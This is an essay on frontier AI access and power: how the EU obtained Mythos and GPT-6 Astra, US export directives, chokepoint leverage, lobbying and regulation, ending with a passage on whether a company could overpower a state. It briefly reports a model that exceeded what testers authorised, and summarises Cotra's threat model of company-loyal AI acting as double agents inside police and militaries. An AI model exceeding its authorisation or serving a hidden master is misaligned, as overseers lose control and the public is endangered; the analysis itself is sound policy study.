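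OpenAI restricts access to its latest models by function. It sells GPT-6 Astra widely, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. At the September launch, OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and later offer looser safeguards through Daybreak, its counterpart to Glasswing. A government can therefore buy Astra without getting the capabilities its cyber agency most wants.

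### The European Union's attempt to get Mythos

No EU body was among the first users of Mythos Preview. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, calling for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

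OpenAI was more forthcoming than Anthropic. On 11 May Politico reported that the Commission was discussing access to an OpenAI model that could find and exploit security flaws. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes OpenAI as a competitor offering itself as an alternative while Anthropic held back. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that the EU obtained the model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that month.

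This gave the EU a good fallback, because the ordinary GPT-5.5 had done about as well as the first version of Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated network attack. The fallback may also have strengthened the EU's position with Anthropic, which had less to gain by holding out once a rival had supplied the EU. But the EU was already pressing Anthropic, and Anthropic was planning to admit more partners.

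Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported.

The two sides still had to agree on terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* says they were discussing how to guarantee secure access on the European side. According to heise, they also had to settle how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see while European bodies used the model.

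Anthropic had also told the Commission that it needed the US government's permission, so EU officials had to negotiate with Washington as well. The June export directive barred all foreigners from Mythos 5. Even after the administration eased the restrictions, foreign institutions' access to Mythos was still unresolved, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

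On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier to approved American organisations. Neither side has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, and The Next Web points out that different versions can produce different results. There is no public sign that Anthropic has since given ENISA anything newer.

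| Government body | Model | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government agencies | Mythos Preview | From April | heise |
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | Before its release | Mediafax |
| European Union | GPT-5.5-Cyber | May | Mint |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | About a week after its release on 3 September | The Next Web |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, but not 5.1 | By 10 September | Business Standard |

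### The company or its government

A dependent state needs approval for access from both the developer and the developer's home government. Either can refuse, and the state may not find out which one did.

The EU waited 156 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the confirmation of ENISA's access. Anthropic took about 54 days to make an offer. The formal US restriction explains only 18 of the remaining 102 days. Disagreements over terms, informal American objections or Anthropic's own caution could explain the rest, but public accounts don't show how much each contributed.

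OpenAI, which answers to the same government as Anthropic, gave ENISA access to Astra within about a week, so the US administration evidently had no blanket objection to European officials using a powerful American model. Anthropic may have been slower by choice, but the administration was also in a dispute with the company and may have given it less freedom. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a disputed claim that the June directive followed Anthropic's decision to share powerful versions of its model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. If the claim is true, Anthropic would have had good reason to wait for explicit permission before giving ENISA access.

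The Trump administration has not published its framework for reviewing new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists as an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A company that wants the administration's goodwill might refuse a foreign ministry access to its models without anyone in Washington asking it to.

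OpenAI has gone along with this process while objecting to it. In June, when it limited GPT-5.6 to users the government had vetted, it said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026).

### Chokepoints

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global economic networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that a state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and the institutions to use that authority. The state can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

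Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian company that runs the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funds. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, on the EU's orders and under threat of American sanctions. Although SWIFT ran the network, governments held the power, and the company, which wanted to stay neutral, gained nothing from either episode.

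Woodward and Rogoyski apply this account to AI and describe the June directive as closing a chokepoint. The directive fits the account well, because Anthropic lost customers by obeying it. In April, by contrast, Anthropic chose its partners by its own criteria, and nobody is known to have ordered it to leave out EU bodies. SWIFT never had that much say over who could use its network. On this evidence, Anthropic mainly controlled the EU's access until late May, and the US government did from mid-June. After the restrictions eased, both had some control, but it is unclear how much each had.

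The panopticon effect explains part of the argument over terms. If ENISA uses Mythos to look for flaws in EU networks and the model runs on Anthropic's computers, a list of unrepaired flaws passes through the company's systems. US law can require American companies to hand over data, including data stored abroad. There is no public evidence that any agency has asked for such a list, but a European security official would want to settle who could obtain it before scanning begins.

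A model is also a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT. A rival payments network is nearly useless until thousands of banks join it, but a ministry can switch to an open-weight model without waiting for others. Woodward and Rogoyski expect coercion to drive customers away, and repeated coercion to drive them away faster. After the June directive, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments doubted they could depend on American models.

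The directive also undercut the administration's policy. Its 2025 AI strategy aimed to spread American AI systems worldwide, but Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the directive gave other governments a sound reason to pursue "AI sovereignty" instead. Many close allies were already using Mythos to find weaknesses, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The US government used its power to switch off a model that allies relied on, which made it riskier for them to rely on the next one.

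### When a developer withholds a model for its own reasons

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what testers authorised it to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

OpenAI was not using the delay to get anything from a customer, so the delay was not leverage. A foreign government that had planned around the October release would still have had to change its plans, and no agreement with Washington would have helped. The disruption was probably short, since OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. Receiving a model that exceeded its instructions would have been worse, particularly for an agency that planned to let it act on live networks.

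Woodward and Rogoyski also point to a financial risk. Developers have borrowed and raised far more than they earn, so a fall in their value could put some of them out of business. They think it more likely that another company would buy such a developer, though its prices and pace of work might change. A dependent state would then have to negotiate with the new owner.

### What governments give in return

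The EU's talks with Anthropic centred on security. A developer that lets a foreign agency use a model with fewer safeguards wants to know who will have access and how the agency will keep intruders out. These demands are reasonable, but they favour governments that already have secure computers and vetted staff. Poorer states with weaker networks may need access more.

The US government asks for more in return for access, and the United Arab Emirates is an example of how much a state may give. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, which had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the two governments announced a partnership built around the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the UAE promised to tighten its rules to stop American technology leaking to others, and to build or finance data centres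 in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

In return, the UAE got American chips and a large data centre that OpenAI would help run. Neither is the same as preferred access to a model, and the June directive covered Emiratis along with all other foreigners.

Even access to chips comes with changing terms. According to Holland & Knight, the November chip rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to the UAE, unless the US government has approved every entity in the deal in advance. If G42 and its partners are on the approved list, the rule may change little for the big projects. But it leaves an American agency to decide which Emirati companies can buy the chips without a licence, eighteen months after the partnership began.

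The same rule extends the condition on China to data centres worldwide that serve Chinese companies. It also adds licence requirements for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with exceptions for some American-linked buyers. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that Southeast Asia has been a main route by which Chinese developers get computing power. He adds that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. He expects the rule's effect to depend on enforcement.

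Dependent states that limit their dealings with China lose part of their fallback. Washington sees a country that removes Chinese equipment and turns away Chinese tenants as a safer partner, but that country would find it harder to turn to China in a later dispute with the United States. It can still download Chinese open-weight models, so it loses more of its fallback for chips and data centres than for models.

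### What dependent states could withhold

Some dependent states are home to companies that make products essential to frontier AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in the same process, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip.

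ASML's machines should give the Netherlands a lot of leverage, because the United States would lose far more if they stopped arriving than Europe would lose by waiting a few months for Mythos. The Netherlands still can't easily use that leverage, for three reasons.

ASML's machines contain important American parts, including a light source made in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate against ASML directly. A halt to deliveries would also work slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have. Few people would believe that the Dutch government would disrupt the world's chip supply and harm one of its country's largest companies to get a cyber agency a model a few weeks sooner. Such a threat might become believable if the United States cut Europe off from AI altogether.

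Japan tried something similar on a smaller scale in 2019. During a dispute over wartime labour, it tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korean manufacturers kept working because Japan continued to grant licences and they found other sources for some supplies. Their government also paid for domestic production. South Korea held its position in the dispute during the first years of the controls, and when Japan lifted them in 2023, it had more suppliers than before.

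The United States is trying to organise these suppliers through Pax Silica. The State Department launched it in December 2025 as a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals through chips to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the early signatories, and the UAE and India joined in early 2026. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign the declaration there.

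The declaration is not legally binding and does not promise any member access to a frontier model. Members can expect investment, coordination and a chance to be heard in Washington. All of its foreign members were subject to the June directive, and two of them, Singapore and the UAE, faced new chip licence requirements in November. Membership may have helped behind the scenes, but it brought no exemption from either measure.

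Anton Leicht, the Carnegie fellow whom Reed interviewed a week after the directive, still thinks that joining the American supply chain is the best near-term strategy for middle powers. He proposes that they host data centres in exchange for access to models, and specialise in what the United States will need once AI speeds up research, such as factories that can make the new medicines and machines. This would create at least some mutual dependence. Leicht admits that the United States would still have more leverage and an incentive to build up its own industry and cut its partners out.

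A data centre may be the best thing a state can offer in return for preferred access, because the host country controls the land and the electricity. A developer that served a tenth of its customers from Norway, for example, would be reluctant to quarrel with the Norwegian government. The developer could move its work elsewhere, but spare computing capacity is scarce. Money invested in the United States gives the investor much less protection, since the US government could freeze it. However, the US government also licenses the chips a data centre needs, and it may not want a foreign government to have this leverage over an American company.

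States could also bargain together. A single country that controls one chokepoint is open to retaliation, but a group that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be harder to punish and could ask for a promise covering all its members. Pax Silica already brings several such countries together, though under an American chairman.

### Galileo, and what a promise would be worth

Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this possibility led Russia to restore its GLONASS system, China to build BeiDou, and even Europe, an American ally for decades, to build Galileo. They think the problem is worse for AI because the models belong to companies with obligations of their own.

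Galileo gave Europe its own satellite navigation signal and also helped it get a stronger assurance of access to GPS. The United States at first opposed the project, but in 2004 it agreed with the EU on compatible signals, so that receivers could use both systems. In 2007 it announced that the next generation of GPS satellites would lack the ability to degrade the civilian signal. Galileo was only part of the reason, because American industry had also wanted an end to the uncertainty. A satellite without that ability is a much stronger assurance than a promise not to use it, although the US military could still jam the signal in a particular area.

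The nearest equivalent for a model would be putting the weights on the ally's own computers. Short of that, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees, which can be worth having even though, as they say, assurances are never fully credible.

A guarantee from the developer alone would be weak, because no contract obliges a company to break its home country's export law. The customers who lost Fable 5 in June usually had no contractual remedy. A guarantee would help against the developer's own decisions, such as ending a service early or favouring another customer. But no sensible developer would promise to deliver a future model on a fixed date, given what OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra.

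The US government could also promise not to block access, but a later administration could revoke that promise. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before its main obligations took effect. A treaty would be harder to undo, but it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a president might still withdraw from it.

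A dependent state should therefore not believe a promise of permanent access. A promise of advance notice is more credible because it commits the United States to less. In the earlier example with invented figures, an agency avoided nearly all of its loss if it could keep the old model running while it installed another. Six months' notice would protect an ally in the same way, and would barely constrain an American government that only wanted to change its policy.

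Notice would be hardest to get in a case like June's. An administration that believes a model can be turned into a cyber weapon won't leave it running for six months because of an agreement, and arguably it shouldn't. The two sides could agree in advance to keep a narrower service running in an emergency, such as an older model or one that only a few vetted defenders can use. The second letter of 26 June did roughly this for American operators of critical infrastructure, two weeks after the shutdown. An allied government could reasonably ask for its own hospitals and power companies to be included from the first day.

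## Whether the need for access weakens regulation

A government that is asking a developer for its best model has a reason not to annoy that developer with strict rules. If this often makes governments hold back, regulation will be weaker than it would otherwise be. The argument has four steps:

1. Governments gain a lot from using the strongest models.
2. Whether they get those models depends partly on the developer's goodwill.
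3. Strict regulation costs a government some of that goodwill, or slows down the models it wants.
4. Governments therefore regulate developers less than they otherwise would.

This would be structural power rather than lobbying, with models taking the place of jobs and investment.

### How well the argument holds together

Governments gain from frontier models, but some gain much more than others. The Pentagon wants help with cyber operations and intelligence, while a US state has no foreign intelligence service and could meet most of its offices' needs with last year's model.

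A developer's goodwill matters most where nobody can compel it to help, as with the tests that AISI and CAISI run with the developer's consent. It matters less when the US government wants to buy a model, because it can choose among several suppliers. A dependent state must also consider Washington's goodwill. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

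A government can also require access by law instead of relying on developers' goodwill, as the EU did with its power to test models. A government that fears being shut out therefore has a reason to regulate more, provided its market is too valuable for developers to leave.

In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In July 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Both cases concerned products for the public. No developer is publicly known to have refused a government agency a model in retaliation for a law, and OpenAI gave the EU's cyber agency GPT-6 Astra a month after the EU gained the power to fine the company.

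The argument also doesn't distinguish between the risk of annoying a developer and the risk of slowing its models, but only the first gives the developer leverage. A government racing China would want fast progress even if it owned every lab. If it rejects a rule to avoid slowing American models, the companies benefit, but the government isn't acting to keep their goodwill.

### Why Washington chose a voluntary accord

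The clearest recent example of light regulation is the White House accord of 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical threats during training and use, and to make sure the models don't hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check the monitoring, followed by an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

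Trump signed the "super intelligence" accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

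Nobody enforces the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so two companies could pass very different audits. It does acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves.

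The accord is weaker evidence for the access argument than it looks. It doesn't promise the government any models, so officials didn't visibly trade leniency for access. One of the signatories had also asked for much stricter rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June Amodei wanted mandatory testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research. A company that had used its leverage to get lenient rules would be unlikely to ask for stricter ones.

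The administration's allies gave their own reasons in September, after Amodei and others called for a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries can "self-regulate" and that rushed rules would lose the race to China. Vice President JD Vance told developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. He also said companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a trojan horse". Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and boasted in the same post of "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *What exactly are the AI chiefs suddenly so worried about?*

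None of them mentioned a fear of losing access to a model, but politicians would rarely admit to that fear, so their silence is weak evidence that they didn't have it. Their worry about China is enough to explain the leniency, however, and an administration anxious for Anthropic's goodwill would not have blacklisted the company in March and shut off its models in June.

The administration also has economic reasons to regulate AI lightly. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth. He didn't claim that growth would have stopped without the AI boom, which probably raised interest rates and electricity prices and reduced other investment. The United States also imports much of the equipment, which reduces the boom's net contribution to GDP.

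Share prices also depend heavily on AI. JPMorgan estimated in September 2025 that AI-related companies had produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. That autumn, Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). A president who fears a market crash would hesitate to restrict AI even if no government agency used it.

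In October 2026, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the bubble bursts, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Local governments have been more willing to turn investment away, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Refusing is easier for a city because it has to live with the noise and electricity demand while most of the growth goes elsewhere.

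### Governments that regulated anyway

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September, the day after the accord, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and it can demand internal documents and take companies to court.

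The FTC's investigation may end without a penalty, and it isn't fully independent of the White House. Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Andrew Ferguson of the FTC helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. The investigation is evidence against the idea that the federal government is afraid to offend developers, but the administration could also use it as a threat in bargaining with them.

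The European Union is the strongest counterexample. The European Commission can fine developers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual turnover, which would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic at its October rate of revenue. Despite pressure from Washington, the Commission has repeatedly said that its digital legislation is not up for negotiation. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August, while it was still waiting for access to Mythos.

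The EU did soften other parts of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, in force since July, postponed the rules for high-risk uses, to December 2027 for those such as hiring and to August 2028 for those such as medical devices. But the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The postponed rules also fall mostly on companies that build AI into products and services. Complaints from European industry and the late arrival of technical standards explain the delay better than a wish for access does.

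In the United States, New York's RAISE Act will require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 20 minutes. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, and California's has been in force since January 2026.

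These state laws are consistent with the access argument. If the need for access weakens regulation, states should regulate more than Washington does, because they have little strategic use for the models, and they do. California's law is harder to reconcile with the economic explanation. Most American frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so it has more investment to lose than almost anywhere else, yet it regulated them before the other states did.

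Britain fits the access argument best because AISI relies on developers' consent for early access to their models. In 2024, the Labour government promised binding rules for the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the rules, partly to stay close to the Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. Neither reason is about access to models, although a government that valued AISI's early access would also have had that reason to delay.

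On present evidence, the need for access is at most a secondary cause of weak regulation, and a stronger one in dependent states than in Washington. If it were the main cause, the governments that most needed to ask for access would regulate least. Britain fits that pattern, but the EU, which spent months asking for access to Mythos, does not.

### Money in the November elections

Ordinary lobbying can produce the same leniency. No government needs a cryptocurrency to defend itself, but crypto companies got friendlier American rules after spending heavily on the 2024 elections. They used a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. HR NEWS describes the AI industry's plan as a copy of crypto's, in which donors build up a large fund, punish politicians who oppose them and spread money among friendly candidates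 in both parties.

The AI industry has two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light federal rules to replace state laws. Public First, founded by two former members of Congress, supports stricter regulation. The table combines NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) with the election filings in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

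| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the money raised |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
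| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's success rate overstates its influence, because many of its candidates held safe seats. Its most notable win was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent nearly twice as much on that race and lost, so money didn't decide the race. The victory also brought more safety advocates into the campaign. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million but withdrew a planned second $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

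By autumn, the industry's money had become a liability for candidates. The Intercept, as relayed by HR NEWS, found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, Leading the Future and a linked committee spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, and she lost (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Candidates who won with the industry's support didn't always stay loyal to it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who then endorsed state AI rules.

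Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, far more than both networks combined, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. He controls a frontier developer, but he mostly backed Republicans in general, so his spending is weak evidence about AI rules. He spent the most on a Senate candidate in Texas, who lost.

The money is likely to work better at blocking laws than at passing them. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts the Democrats at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. An AI bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that normally end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override him. An industry that wants no law would need only 34 senators to sustain the veto.

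Lobbying and the need for access also influence different people. A member of Congress worries about attack ads, while the head of a cyber agency worries about losing early use of a model. The best evidence for the access argument would be a defence or intelligence agency opposing a rule inside the government because a developer might withhold something from the agency if the rule passed. No such case is public. Neither explanation accounts for the developers that ask for stricter rules.

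### What the developers asked for on 30 November

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a column headlined "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!", describes a seemingly coordinated burst of appeals for regulation from AI leaders. On 30 November, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for limits on their own industry. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

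*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for a federal law. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) gives more detail. The last column of the table is inferred from how each rule would work.

| Principle | What a developer would have to do | Who would feel it most |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess an advanced model before training it or using it internally | The smallest companies covered |
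| Testing and audits | Submit to independent tests; the government could block an unsafe model | Whoever has the most capable model |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders the access an employee has | Companies with the most to hide |
| Speed limit | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor | Whoever has the best model for AI research |
| Pacing | Meet safety thresholds before going further | The leaders, unless they have already passed the thresholds |

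Amodei still rejects a full pause, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

OpenAI's memo, by Altman and Brockman, calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI thinks perplexity, alongside other tests, is the most promising basis for these thresholds.

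Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Formally, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. The result depends on the text, so a regulator would have to test every company's model on the same text. Perplexity would also miss many skills that a model gains in later training, such as how to carry out a long cyberattack, so OpenAI's other tests would have to catch those.

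Common Dreams considers Amodei's plan more detailed than anything from the other large companies. Altman has been less insistent on a law. In September, he welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said labs needn't wait for legislation, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

### Capture or sincere demand

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He said its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells only one family of models, but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. National Review's editors were also suspicious and thought Amodei and Altman would benefit if the government entrenched their companies "as virtual utilities". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate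 AI*, reported a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

The economist George Stigler made the standard case for this suspicion in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. This can happen even when companies are sincere. Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. Amodei may believe everything in his essay and still help to write a law that protects Anthropic, so the details of the law are better evidence of capture than anyone's motives.

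Fixed costs are the easiest part to check. If assessments, audits and evaluators cost a company $50 million a year, that would be about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a company that takes in $100 million. A law can avoid this disparity by exempting smaller companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should spare companies far from the frontier.

The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, shows how such an exemption might work. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an essay critical of the bill, explains that only "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire licensed outside assessors. The hypothetical $50 million would be at most 1 percent of such a company's revenue. The essay's main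 concern is that a shortage of assessors could leave a newly large company waiting for months while its money runs out.

An exemption would answer much of Sacks's objection, but it would weaken the law as a safety measure. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and alter. If the law covers those models, Sacks is largely right about the costs. Neither covering nor exempting them proves capture, but a company that wanted to burden its competitors would prefer that the law cover them.

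Where the law sets its thresholds matters even more. A threshold just above the best existing model would bind OpenAI and Anthropic first and let others catch up while those two waited. The law would bind only the companies behind them if it set a threshold the two had already passed and exempted models already on sale. By this test, Amodei's waiting period seems to go against his own interests, because it would mostly slow the developer whose model helps most with research. The restrictions on Chinese open-weight models that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for look more like capture, because they would remove a cheap competitor without burdening either company.

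It also matters whether anyone can block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A company could support that rule with little risk. Amodei's proposal is tougher because it includes the power to block a release, although Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also warns against regulatory power that is too broad or heavy-handed.

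Companies can show they are sincere by following the rules before any law requires them to. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says it has begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI says its September pause in training put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. Voluntary delays are also easy to reverse, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have needed the six weeks anyway.

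Political donations are a less reliable sign. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First supported candidates who want stricter rules, but a company seeking regulatory capture would also fund candidates who would write the rules it wanted. Brockman's record is harder to explain. In a single year he funded a network that fights strict regulation, signed the voluntary accord, and co-wrote a memo asking for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind after the summer's incidents. He may also want one federal standard instead of many state laws, which is consistent with all three actions.

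Some Democrats think the proposals would require too little of the companies. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In September, Representative Ro Khanna called for civil and criminal liability when AI does illegal things, according to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). None of Amodei's five principles is a liability rule. Liability would strongly constrain the largest developers, because they have the most users and the most money to lose, and it would not require new assessors. A smaller company would pay little unless its model did harm.

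Developers' positions on state laws would be another test of whether they sincerely support regulation. A federal law that replaced state laws could look strict and still leave developers with fewer obligations than they have now. The FRONTIER Act would override some state rules, and OpenAI's lobbyists have supported provisions of the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI would give much better evidence of sincerity if they backed a federal law that left New York's law in force.

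## Whether a company could become more powerful than a state

Laws and contracts bind a developer only while the state can enforce them. The strongest claim about developers' power is that one could gain capabilities its own government could neither match nor restrain. Such a company could ignore an order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market.

Revenue is a poor guide to how close any company is to becoming more powerful than a state. No company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, and Anthropic's annualized revenue in October was less than 0.1 percent. But a company wouldn't need to be that rich if it alone had AI that could break into military networks or design new weapons.

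### Cotra's argument

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made the case that a company could become more powerful than a state on 5 June 2026, a week before the export directive. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) begins with the claim that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software owners already use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Cotra expects that auditors will need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, and that every country's military will eventually depend on it completely.

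This doesn't currently make any one company indispensable, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for about two years. Cotra thinks that could change once AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger difference in capability. She sees a good chance that a company slightly ahead at that point would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's, though she stresses that this depends on how fast the feedback loop runs.

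The leading company could then overpower its government in two ways. It could train its AI to obey the company or its chief executive and then sell it to the police and the military, which would in effect fill those agencies with double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. In both cases the AI does what the company wants, so the danger remains even if researchers learn to control AI perfectly.

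### Defending against AI with AI

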